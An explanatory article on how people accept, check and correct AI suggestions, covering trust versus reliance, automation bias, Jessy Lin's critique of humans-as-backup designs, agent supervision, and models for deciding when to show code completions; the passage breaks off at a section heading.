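# How people use, check and correct AI suggestions

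## What an AI suggestion is and what people can do with it

An AI suggestion is output from an artificial intelligence system that a person can accept, reject or edit before it takes effect. The quality of the final result depends partly on how often the system is right and partly on what the person does with each suggestion. Researchers in psychology, aviation safety and human-computer interaction have studied how people respond to automated systems for decades, first with autopilots and alarms and now mostly with language models.

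AI suggestions vary in form and in how people accept them. In code completion, a programmer types the first line of a function and the editor shows likely next lines in grey. The programmer can insert them with one keystroke or dismiss them by typing on. A translator may start from a machine-translated draft and correct it sentence by sentence, which translators call post-editing, and accepts a sentence by leaving it unchanged. When a traveller asks an airline's chatbot about refunds, the chatbot replies with a paragraph that has no accept button, so the traveller accepts the answer by acting on it, perhaps by buying a ticket.

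Acting on a chat answer can have legal consequences. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

Every suggestion passes through roughly the same stages: the system shows it, and the person reads it, perhaps checks it, and then accepts, edits or rejects it. People often skip the check. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it and relying on it. A reader may suspect an error without checking, check and miss the error, or rely on the answer despite the suspicion. Most experiments record only the final decision. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' summary table examine reliance, but only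 six examine checking and two examine suspicion.

The product also affects what an observer can see. A code editor can log the keystroke that inserts a completion, whereas a chat log contains only the user's next message. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, notes that chat logs show little about users' private beliefs and later decisions.

Editing is harder to measure than accepting or rejecting, because a person can discard a suggestion's sentences and keep its ideas. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about an O. Henry short story, with or without AI help, and compared each text with the AI's version in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. They included the unaided texts to measure how much resemblance arises by chance. Writers who saw a complete AI answer produced text closer to it. But the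 analytical task always came with a complete answer and the creative task with an outline, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of format and task. The researchers had screened the suggestions for accuracy, and they call the borrowing "adoption" because copying from a sound text is not necessarily a mistake.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a suggestion, so two people can rely on the same suggestion while holding opposite opinions of the system behind it.

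Lee and See place trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so other factors can affect whether an operator acts on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also influence the decision.

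A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of behaviour, though it is much easier to collect because the researcher needs neither a log of decisions nor an answer key. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

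In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.5. For one group of 37 students, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. These students still adopted its answer 61% of the time, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. Yet when an exit survey asked how likely they would be to follow such advice in a real situation, their average rating was 2.5 out of 7.

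Some of that gap has innocent explanations. Students had little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question, and the assistant's answer was correct for about half of them, so following it was not always an error. Students also took the survey after the last round of feedback. Across the experiments, they mostly relied more on assistants they rated higher. For example, they gave the always-correct assistant a higher rating, 4.1, and followed it more often, 95% of the time. The ratings ranked the assistants correctly but were a poor guide to how often people would follow the worst one.

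*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a moderate positive correlation (0.425) between trust in the system and agreement with its advice across all participants. The correlation was negative within each of the three conditions that the study lists separately, though in one of them it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Because the direction changes with how the data are grouped, both results call for caution. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," which suggests that low trust and high agreement could go together when people check a suggestion and find it correct.

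Convenience can also lead people to rely on AI systems they do not fully trust. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI systems despite complaining of their fabrications, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The paper attributes this to how easy the systems were to approach and to social barriers that kept students from human experts, whom they trusted more. Such interviews can suggest why students rely on AI, but they cannot establish how common this pattern is.

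Satisfaction is no better a measure of how well people use a system's outputs. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing a car in which participants found search with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. A questionnaire is still the right way to find out what people think of a system, but researchers have to watch what people do with each output to learn whether they accept the correct ones and reject the errors.

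### Automation bias

Researchers first studied misplaced reliance in cockpits, ships and factory control rooms. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined *misuse* as overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and *disuse* as the neglect of automation that could have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If the dangerous condition is rare, even a sensitive alarm will mostly go off when there is no danger, and operators learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how it will affect the people who must work with it.

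Lee and See give examples of both kinds of failure. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits.

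*Automation bias* is a narrower term than misuse. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits, used it for the errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of vigilantly looking for information themselves. These can be errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it.

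Both kinds of error can occur with AI suggestions. A programmer commits an error of commission by inserting a faulty completion without reading it. If a translator relies on a machine draft and doesn't notice that a sentence from the original is missing, that is an error of omission.

Automation bias describes how a person reaches a decision, while overreliance describes the decision itself. A translator who carefully checks a suggested sentence, misses a subtle mistake and accepts the sentence has shown overreliance without automation bias.

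### Four outcomes and a worked example

If every suggestion is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this scheme in about ten of them. The scheme does not show whether a person who accepted a suggestion would have reached the same answer anyway, a known weakness that more formal measures are meant to fix.

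An invented example shows how the four outcomes affect the final result. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, then rejects the other 10 and does that work alone. Working alone, this user is right 70% of the time.

The acceptance rate is 90%, since the user accepts 90 of the 100 suggestions. Overreliance is 14 in 20 and underreliance is 4 in 80. The final number of right results is the number of right suggestions accepted plus 70% of the number rejected:

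76 + 0.7 × 10 = 83

The system alone would have produced 80 right results and the person alone 70, so the pair does better than either, which researchers call complementary performance. Suppose the user works with the same model but accepts only 5 of the wrong suggestions, and changes nothing else. The user then rejects 19 suggestions instead of 10, and the total becomes 76 + 0.7 × 19 = 89.3, or about 89.

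| What the invented user does | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Right results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts nine in ten without telling right from wrong | 72 | 18 | 90% | 79 |
| Original example | 76 | 14 | 90% | 83 |
| Accepts fewer wrong ones | 76 | 5 | 81% | about 89 |
| Judges every suggestion correctly | 80 | 0 | 80% | 94 |

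The acceptance rate is a poor guide to the outcome here. Two users with a 90% acceptance rate finish with 79 and 83 right results, and the improvement from 83 to 89 comes with a lower acceptance rate. A company that tuned its product to raise the acceptance rate could easily make its users' work worse.

The two kinds of error also affect the number of right results by different amounts. Each additional wrong suggestion that the user rejects adds 0.7 of a right result on average, because the user has a 70% chance of getting the item right alone. Each right suggestion that the user rejects loses only 0.3. This user should therefore redo any item on which the suggestion has less than a 70% chance of being right. Someone who is right only 30% of the time alone gains 0.3 by rejecting a wrong suggestion and loses 0.7 by rejecting a right one, so advice to "be more sceptical" suits a strong user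 better than a weak one.

The arithmetic generously assumes that the user is as accurate on the rejected items as on the others. Items the system gets wrong may well be hard for the person too. If the user gets only half of the rejected items right, the totals drop from 83 to 81 and from about 89 to between 85 and 86. The example also assumes that checking takes no time or effort, and it ignores editing, which means correcting a wrong suggestion without starting again.

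### From a few words to whole pieces of work

Early code completions were often only a few words or a single line, so a programmer could read them at a glance. An *agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, editing files and running commands as it goes. It can produce a finished program or a complete data analysis. The person can still accept, edit or reject the result, but has far more to check.

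Jones and colleagues worked this way in 2026 on the experiments described above. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and check the code for their analyses and figures, edit parts of the manuscript and assemble materials for publication. They state that they verified all of this work and take full responsibility for it. They also had a language model, GPT-5.5, label 3,563 conversations for 14 features each, which comes to nearly 50,000 judgements, too many to review comfortably one at a time. Two of the researchers independently labelled a validation set and compared their labels on 140 conversations with the model's. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

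## Jessy Lin's case for redesigning how people and AI work together

In most experiments on reliance, the system makes a suggestion and the person decides what to do with it. Jessy Lin, a computer scientist, questioned this arrangement in *Rethinking human-AI interaction* (2020), a long essay for general readers. She argued that companies were building machines to do a whole job alone and adding people to catch the failures. She thought many products would work better if designers started from the way people already do the job.

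Lin worked at the time for Lilt, a company that makes translation software. Her career profile on The Org, *Jessy Lin*, dates her research and product work there from September 2019 to August 2022. Lilt's software is one of the main examples in the essay, so she knew it firsthand but was not a neutral judge of it. She later earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and the university's theses listed in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) include hers, *Collaborative Language Agents*. A version of Lin's homepage from her final year as a student also lists a visiting research post at Meta.

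### Punch cards and the Big Red Button

Lin begins with the first three decades of computing, when programmers wrote programs on paper, took them to a lab to be turned into punched cards, and left the cards with an operator who fed them into the mainframe in batches. They collected a printout the next day. Often the printout showed only an error on some line, so they corrected the line and waited again. J.C.R. Licklider, one of the pioneers of interactive computing, thought this was hopeless for military command, because nobody can stop to write a program in the middle of a battle. He wanted a screen on which a person could change a model directly and see the result immediately.

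In Lin's view, machine learning in 2020 was still at the punch-card stage. To change how a system behaved, people had to label more examples, retrain it and see what came out, and they had few ways to step in while it was working. She credits new kinds of interaction, such as the mouse, windows and hyperlinks, with much of the usefulness computers later gained, and she expected AI to gain as much from a similar change.

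The history only partly supports this analogy. Windows and mice also needed cheap processors and memory. Better interaction and more powerful machines arrived together, so we can't tell from the story of the punch card how much each contributed.

Lin describes the usual ambition of machine learning as a "Big Red Button" that someone presses to have a machine learn a specific task, with most of the complexity hidden. When the machine is not good enough to work alone, companies usually have it try first and a person take over if it fails. Lin calls this arrangement *humans-as-backup*. For example, a car drives itself until the road becomes difficult and the driver has to take the wheel. A customer-service program handles a request until it can no longer interpret what the customer says, then passes the customer to an employee.

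The industry's phrase, "human in the loop", is much looser. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) pointed out that technology leaders often promise to keep humans in the loop without settling who they are or where they fit in the process. Lin's term is useful because it specifies that the machine works first and a person steps in only when needed.

### Why companies choose a human backup, and why it tends to stay

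The main attraction of hybrid systems is the training data they produce. *Rethinking hybrid human-AI systems* (2020), an earlier and shorter version of Lin's essay, gives the example of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. When Alexa fails to understand a request, a worker transcribes the recording, and Amazon uses the transcript to train the speech recogniser. The company collects correct answers for exactly the cases its system cannot yet handle. Each round of training should leave fewer failures and less work for people, until the company no longer needs the workers.

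Lin adds two reasons that have more to do with habit and money. Researchers develop and compare models on well-defined tasks because scoring a prediction is easier than studying how it fits into someone's working day, and companies that grow out of this research keep thinking in terms of tasks. People are also slower and more expensive than software, so a business that hopes for high margins has a strong incentive to treat its human workers as temporary.

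But the temporary workers often stay. Lin quotes the founder of Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck company that had just closed, who complained that improvement becomes more expensive as a system gets better. In a hypothetical example, a company that reviews 10,000 cases will find about 100 failures to learn from if its system fails once in 100 cases, but only about one if it fails once in 10,000. The remaining failures are also stranger and less alike, so learning from one helps the system less with the next.

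Sometimes the task also changes. New memes keep appearing on Facebook and people's views of what is offensive change, so the company needs people to keep labelling new examples for its moderation systems, even if last year's model was good.

These are good reasons to expect the backup role to last, but Lin's evidence that it usually does is anecdotal. It consists of Starsky's failure, the example of Facebook and an observation by the venture capital firm a16z that companies generally need people in the loop to reach high accuracy. None of this shows how often companies have succeeded in removing the people.

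### Why people make poor backups

A person who waits for a machine to fail has to notice the failure, understand the situation and act, often with little time. Lin cites the American Bar Association as saying that a driver's chances of taking over successfully depend on road conditions, how and when the car warns the driver, how fast the driver can take in the scene, and how the car hands over control.

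Lin reports that drivers using automation take up to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than people driving manually. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 42 metres in that time. If the driver is also doing something else, like reading a text message, she puts the figure as high as 25 seconds, or almost 700 metres at the same speed. Her wording doesn't make clear whether the 25 seconds is an extra delay or the driver's whole reaction time. Both figures are maximums, so they are less informative about the typical driver than an average would be.

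Lin concludes that combining person and machine in this way gives the worst of both worlds, but her figures don't establish this. Slow reactions make each handover more dangerous, but the total risk also depends on how often handovers happen and how many accidents the automation prevents between them. To support her conclusion, she would need crash rates for manual, automated and shared driving.

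The problem also differs between jobs. A lawyer reviewing a contract that a machine has marked up does not have to react within seconds, but may not read a clause the machine missed, which is closer to automation bias. Lin's broader point is that in both cases the designers built the process around what the machine could do and gave the person whatever was left, with an interface she calls an afterthought.

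### Change the loop

Lin sorts her alternatives into changes to the loop, the inputs and the outputs. Changes to the loop affect who starts and who decides when the machine helps. Her main example is translation.

Lin illustrates how post-editing can go wrong with an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who translated a German passage himself and then ran it through Google Translate in 2018. The passage explained that universities would not even consider women as scholars. German marks a female scientist with the ending *-in*, but Google Translate left out this distinction and produced "scientists did not question anyway", which loses the point of the sentence. A translator who starts from that draft has to read it, find the error and then translate the sentence again from scratch.

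In the arrangement Lin prefers, the translator starts the sentence and the software suggests a continuation. The translator either accepts it with a keystroke or types a different word to get a new continuation from that point. Lin calls this *mixed-initiative* because the person and the machine take turns directing the work. Code completion works in much the same way, and Lin later described Lilt's product as a Copilot for expert translators, after the programming assistant.

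With this arrangement, a poor continuation takes the translator only a glance to read and the next keystroke replaces it, whereas a poor draft of a whole paragraph has already set the structure of every sentence in it. The translator also decides case by case which phrases to leave to the machine, so nobody has to predict which ones it will get right.

Lin's evidence that this method is better is thin, however. She writes that translators hate post-editing and that their edited texts still read like machine output. She supports this with two anecdotes, Hofstadter's single passage and the recollection of Robert Beyer, a Brown University professor who wrote in 1965 that editing machine translations from Russian took him at least as long as translating from scratch. Beyer's anecdote also concerns much older technology. Lin also claims that a mixed-initiative loop guarantees high-quality output,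 which cannot be right, because a hurried translator can accept a bad continuation as easily as overlook a bad sentence in a draft.

The best measured result she cites comes from a different field, *human-guided search*, in which a person works with a program that looks for a good solution to a problem such as a delivery route or a staff schedule. The person can add constraints or alter a solution by hand during the search. The researchers who built the system found that the program alone needed an average of more than an hour to match or beat ten minutes of guided search. That is strong evidence that people can contribute something the program lacks. Whether guided search is worthwhile depends on prices, since an hour of computing usually costs much less than ten minutes of someone's attention.

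Mixed-initiative systems also produce data. If the software proposes one word and the translator deliberately picks another, the company learns something about both the sentence and the translator. Lin sees this as an advantage because experts improve the model by doing their normal work. But Advait Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that calling AI use "collaboration" denies credit to the people whose labour went into the AI and hides an often exploitative relationship between those who produce AI and those who use it. His objection applies to Lin's translators, because a better interface does not settle who should benefit from their data, and they may be training a system that their customers later use to pay them less.

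### Change the inputs

Labelling examples is an indirect way for people to tell a model what they want. A moderator who marks a message as toxic knows which word or tone made it toxic, but the label records only the verdict, so the model needs many labels to infer the reason. Lin wanted people to be able to state their reasons more directly.

One of her examples is SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A pathologist gives it an image and it finds similar images from earlier cases. But images can be similar in many ways, and the kind of similarity that matters changes from case to case. A doctor in a study of such tools said inflammation might be interesting at one point and a distraction at another.

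SMILY lets the pathologist adjust the search with sliders, one for each medical concept. The system represents every image as a long list of numbers, which serves as the image's position in a space where similar images lie close together. Some directions in that space correspond to concepts that doctors recognise, such as how far the glands in the tissue have fused. In simplified form, if **q** is the position of the pathologist's image and **v** is the direction for fused glands, then moving the slider by an amount *a* makes the system search near a new position:

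**q** + *a***v**

A larger *a* brings up images with more fused glands, and a negative *a* brings up images with fewer. This doesn't require retraining the model. The prototype's designers chose its concepts in advance, but Lin suggests that a doctor could define a new one by labelling about 20 examples.

Her other example, Snorkel, lets experts write down rules of thumb. Suppose someone wants to train a program to recognise spam among YouTube comments. They look at a few comments instead of labelling thousands by hand, and notice that spam often contains phrases such as "my channel" and many spelling mistakes. They write a rule for each pattern and run the rules over a large set of unlabelled comments. The rules will often be wrong and will sometimes contradict each other. A crude rule about the word "my", for example, could flag "this is my favorite song". Snorkel combines the rules' results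 statistically into one probable label for each comment, and the person then trains an ordinary model on those labels.

Lin describes how Google did this with Gmail. Its engineers had spent years writing rules to pull details such as order numbers out of emails, and they reused those rules to produce training data for a machine-learning system. A real deployment is better evidence than a thought experiment, but these engineers were experienced at writing rules. Many experts cannot easily say how they recognise a doubtful contract or a suspicious shadow on a scan, so their rules may capture only the easy part of what they know.

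### Change the outputs

Lin's last proposed change is for machine learning to produce simulations that people can experiment with. A predicted answer is of limited use to someone who does not yet understand the problem, and Lin thinks a simulation could help them more.

She describes the AI Economist, a project by Salesforce and academic economists in which simulated workers gather resources, trade and pay tax. The workers learn by *reinforcement learning*, trying many actions and repeating those that bring a higher reward. The less skilled began to specialise in gathering and selling materials, which the more skilled bought and used for building. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which lowered their average tax rate. A second layer of learning searched for tax rates that produced the best combination of equality and productivity, given how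 the workers reacted.

The resulting schedule looked unlike the American one, and it also did well by the same measure in experiments with human players. Lin wants policymakers to use such a simulation to see a policy's side effects and perhaps discover that they chose the wrong goal. For example, a government trying to maximise equality and productivity together might see that the best schedule by that measure left one group in extreme poverty, and realise that it had always wanted to avoid that. She does not want governments to adopt the schedule itself, since the model leaves out most of politics and society.

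The experiment with human players tested the tax schedule. It did not test whether using the simulation helped anyone understand taxation better or make better decisions, as Lin's argument requires. A vivid but inaccurate simulation could also make a policymaker more confident in a mistake.

### When a human backup is good enough

Lin sees humans-as-backup as a system on its way to full automation. She says this makes sense under three conditions and gives clear examples of each.

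| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is already near what the job needs | Everyday use of Google Translate | Driverless cars, as she saw them in 2020 |
| The stated objective is the whole problem | Cooling a data centre | Recommending videos to people who also want to explore new interests and not waste their day |
| The machine should be responsible for the task | Sorting product photographs into categories | Deciding whom to hire or whom to send to prison |

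Lin thinks few applications meet all three. She expected people to stay involved for the foreseeable future in conversational assistants, high-stakes medicine and the analysis of legal documents.

The condition on performance is the hardest to apply. Lin admits that nobody knows in advance how much data a system will need to become reliable enough, so a company may have to spend the money before it learns whether it was close. She suggests the prospects are better when the task is a standard one for machine learning, its unusual cases are well understood, or users can tolerate mistakes.

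It is also the only condition that better technology can satisfy by itself. If models improve quickly, a product that failed the test one year may pass it the next. But a more accurate recommendation system still serves the wrong goal if its owners have set it to maximise viewing time, and a court may want a judge to be responsible for a sentence even when a program predicts reoffending more accurately. Lin's argument about the limits of machines in 2020 therefore has to be checked against what machines can do now, but the argument about goals and responsibility does not depend on those limits.

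The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) draws a similar line between automation tools, which work without oversight, and collaboration tools. Cash machines and automatic gearboxes are automation tools, and few people miss the skills they replaced. The distinction is harder to apply to a profession like radiology. A program may automate one task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, but the full range of a radiologist's work still can't be automated.

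### What became of chess teams, driverless cars and machine translation

Chess is where events have most clearly contradicted Lin. In *freestyle* chess, players may consult any computer program they like, and she wrote that teams of people and machines consistently beat machines alone. Her example is a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs, rated 1381 and 1685, used several ordinary computers to defeat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was rated above 2600. The amateurs said afterwards that they knew which program was stronger in each kind of position and switched between them.

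The story illustrates the value of knowing one's tools, but Dobrov was using a computer too, so the match could not show that a human-machine team would beat a machine alone. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player. In correspondence chess, where players may use them freely and have days to think, the leading players now draw nearly all their games. Human judgement now adds very little to the choice of a move. The period Lin was describing, when machines were strong enough to help people but still weak enough to need their help, has ended in chess.

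The record is more mixed for driverless cars. In her 2020 essay, Lin reported an industry consensus that reliable ones were at least ten years away. In October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in the Phoenix area, and it later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. In those places the technology arrived much sooner than she expected.

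Waymo succeeded partly by avoiding the handover Lin had criticised, in which a person must take the wheel at short notice. In unclear situations, a car can request guidance from a remote employee while it keeps driving itself. People remain as backups, which supports Lin's view that the role tends to last, but the company has redesigned the role so it doesn't depend on a distracted driver's reflexes. Her warning about delayed reactions still fully applies to the many privately owned cars that steer themselves but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to intervene.

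Machine translation has improved a great deal since Hofstadter's test, and language models can now translate long passages fluently. Lin used the examples of a marketing department that needs an informal tone and a healthcare company that needs to keep to a list of approved medical terms to show why accuracy on a standard test was not enough. Users can now meet part of these needs by telling the model what they want in ordinary words, without any special interface.

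Yet post-editing, the arrangement Lin hoped to replace, is still an ordinary part of commercial translation and has had an international standard, ISO 18587, since 2017. Better drafts make it less wasteful because translators discard fewer sentences, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot in fluent text. Lin later studied the reverse order, in which a person translates first and a model looks for mistakes.

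Lin also expected products designed around people to win customers, because they would attract skilled users and learn from them. There is little sign that this happened on its own. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, found little evidence that the principles of human-centred AI had led to patents or real-world impact. Lin blamed the profit motive for the neglect of human users, while Constantinides and Quercia partly blame the incentives of researchers in human-computer interaction and want the field to reward practical results. However, Johnivan (2026), in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, reports that investors put 480 million dollars into the first funding round of Humans&, a new company that says it will build AI around people, though this does not yet show whether its products work.

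### Conversation became the main interface

Near the end of her essay, Lin warned against assuming that better interaction would come from conversational machines like those in science fiction. The most important advances in the past, she wrote, had been simple tools such as the mouse, the hyperlink and the spreadsheet. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatting by text soon became the usual way for the public to use AI.

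This counts against what Lin expected of conversation but fits much of what she wanted from it. In a conversation, people can state a goal, see a result and correct it at once, without labelling examples. They can also mix broad requests with small complaints. The Berkeley researcher J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira gives two examples in BAIR (2026), a showcase of the university's AI graduates. One user asks for a game to help a child learn to read, and another tells a cooking assistant to stop claiming that it has tasted the food. Before language models, a designer would have had to build separate controls for such different requests.

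Language also has limits as a control. A pathologist can probably set or reset a slider for fused glands faster than they can describe the amount they want. Zamfirescu-Pereira studies these limits and builds systems that combine conversation with structured controls. Lin's later research also moved towards conversation. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which she wrote with three colleagues, introduces a set of tests in which an assistant has to help people with decisions such as planning a trip.

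### People who supervise agents

The mixed-initiative pattern suited suggestions of a few words, but an agent may work for minutes or hours before the user sees anything. In one respect this brings back the batch processing that Lin describes in the opening pages, where the user submits a job, leaves, and comes back to find out whether it worked.

In 2026, many people who supervise agents let the agent try first and step in when it gets stuck or produces something wrong. This is almost exactly Lin's definition of humans-as-backup, the arrangement she advised against. A sceptic could argue that users have chosen this arrangement and would probably have abandoned it if it were as bad as she claimed. They may accept the tedium of reviewing because an agent saves them far more work than completing a line of code did.

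Evidence on how many people work this way, and how well they do it, is still largely anecdotal. Commentators also disagree about whether AI systems are coming to need people more or less. In 2025, Axios described agents as assistants that need less supervision than chatbots. Hobson (2026), in *The other side of human-centred AI*, summarises an essay by the Cambridge researcher Umang Bhatt, who suggests that the new systems may increasingly depend on people. Both could be true if each agent needs less help but people run many more of them.

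Supervising an agent also differs from sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car. The supervisor chooses the task, can usually stop the agent and seldom has to react within seconds. Some supervisors, like factory inspectors, check only a sample of the work, as Jones and colleagues did with their language model's labels. Such a check can show that the error rate is acceptable, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

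Lin later argues that the shortage has moved from machine ability to human attention. In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, an essay mainly about training assistants with simulated users, Lin and Tomlin (2025) observe that anyone can start 100 agents to write code or search websites, but that people are already the "bottleneck". A book-length report does not help a reader who cannot use it. They also argue that some of the hardest problems are hard to define rather than hard to solve, so they call for more interaction with people and less autonomy. Their example is an agent that searches for a safe and affordable home in New York and returns four properties. Few buyers would purchase one without going through the reasons, and those who did go through them might find they had left out something they cared about.

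Lin and Tomlin propose that a coding assistant should not hand over a 10,000-line change all at once, even if it can keep track of every line. It could divide the change into parts that a person can check, and perhaps present them in an order that makes the whole easier to understand. The assistant would still make the first attempt, as in humans-as-backup, but its designers would plan the result around the person reviewing it.

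## Deciding when to show a suggestion

Even people who ignore a one-line suggestion give it some attention. They notice the grey text, read enough to judge it, and then have to return to what they were thinking about. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) analysed two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. GitHub Copilot showed them about 100 suggestions per hour of coding, and they accepted about a fifth. If each of the other 80 took two seconds to read and dismiss, they would take up nearly three minutes of every hour, not counting any lost concentration.

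### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a general rule for when a program should act without being told to. Its example was LookOut, which read the email a user had open, estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A text classifier made the estimate, starting with about 1,000 example messages and learning from what the user did.

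The program can act or wait, and the user either wants the action or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. The designer gives each one a value, or *utility*. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the program should act when the expected utility of acting is higher than that of waiting:

*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted) > *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

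Call the gain from a wanted action *B* and the loss from an unwanted one *C*, both compared with waiting. The inequality then reduces to a threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that an accepted code completion saves 4 seconds, after subtracting the time to read it, and a rejected one wastes 2 seconds. Showing a completion then saves time on average only if its chance of acceptance is above a threshold of 2 / (4 + 2), or one third. At a 25% chance, showing it wastes half a second on average (0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2), and at 50% it saves one second.

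The threshold depends on the user's situation. It rises to two thirds if the programmer is concentrating hard and loses 8 seconds to an unwanted completion instead of 2. Horvitz made the same point about attention, and added that the threshold should fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

LookOut could also ask the user first. Suppose that asking saves 3 seconds if the user wants the appointment and loses 1 second if not, while acting at once still saves 4 seconds or loses 2. LookOut should then wait if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below one quarter, ask if it is between one quarter and one half, and act if it is higher.

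Timing matters as well as probability. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at a message before they opened the calendar and found that they took longer over long messages, so he made LookOut wait longer before making its offer on those. He reported no measurement of the time LookOut saved, so the paper supports his reasoning more than it supports LookOut's usefulness.

### A filter that learns from programmers' responses

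For code completion, Mozannar and colleagues split the costs further. A programmer who sees a suggestion spends time checking it, then either accepts and edits it or rejects it and writes the code by hand. If writing takes as long after a rejection as it would have without the suggestion, the threshold is:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

This formula gives the invented completion a threshold of one third if it takes 2 seconds to check and replaces 6 seconds of typing, with no editing or waiting. If an accepted completion needs 3 seconds of editing, the threshold doubles to two thirds.

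The researchers could not use the full formula because the times in it were too hard to predict. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, little better than guessing the median every time. So they predicted only whether the programmer would accept each suggestion, and hid those with a low predicted chance.

The acceptance model used the surrounding code, the suggestion and its length, Copilot's confidence, the programmer's last five responses and, in one version, the programmer's identity. It was right 81% of the time for programmers who were not in its training data, only slightly better than always predicting rejection, which would be right nearly 80% of the time. In a more informative test, which paired an accepted suggestion with a rejected one, the model scored the accepted one higher in 78% of pairs.

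The filter works in two stages. A first model uses only the code and the recent session to decide whether to show a suggestion. If its prediction is confident enough, that decision is final and is made before Copilot generates anything. For example, someone who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row will probably reject the next. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model, which also uses the suggestion itself, decides whether to show it.

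The researchers tested the filter on past sessions, in which programmers had accepted 22.5% of all suggestions. A cautious setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and avoided generating 12.9%. An aggressive setting, which left out the cost of generating suggestions, hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

| | No filter | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
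| Hidden, would have been rejected | 0 | 240 | 483 |
| Hidden, would have been accepted | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Still shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

The paper gives an acceptance rate of 45.6% under the aggressive setting, but warns that this is probably too high. Its formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, about 10, but it should remove all 46 that the filter wrongly hid.

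Whether the aggressive setting is worth using depends on how much time a rejected suggestion wastes and how much an accepted one saves, which the researchers could not predict. If a rejected suggestion wastes 2 seconds and an accepted one saves 4, hiding 483 bad suggestions saves 966 seconds and hiding 46 good ones loses 184. If the programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a quarter of a second, hiding the bad ones saves only about 121 seconds, less than the 184 lost, so the filter does more harm than good.

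What the programmer is doing at the time also matters. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about new code or reading documentation. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of a model's predictions from 62% to 84%. An editor's logs don't contain these labels, so a filter has to infer the programmer's activity, which Horvitz thought should change the threshold.

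### Filters in live products

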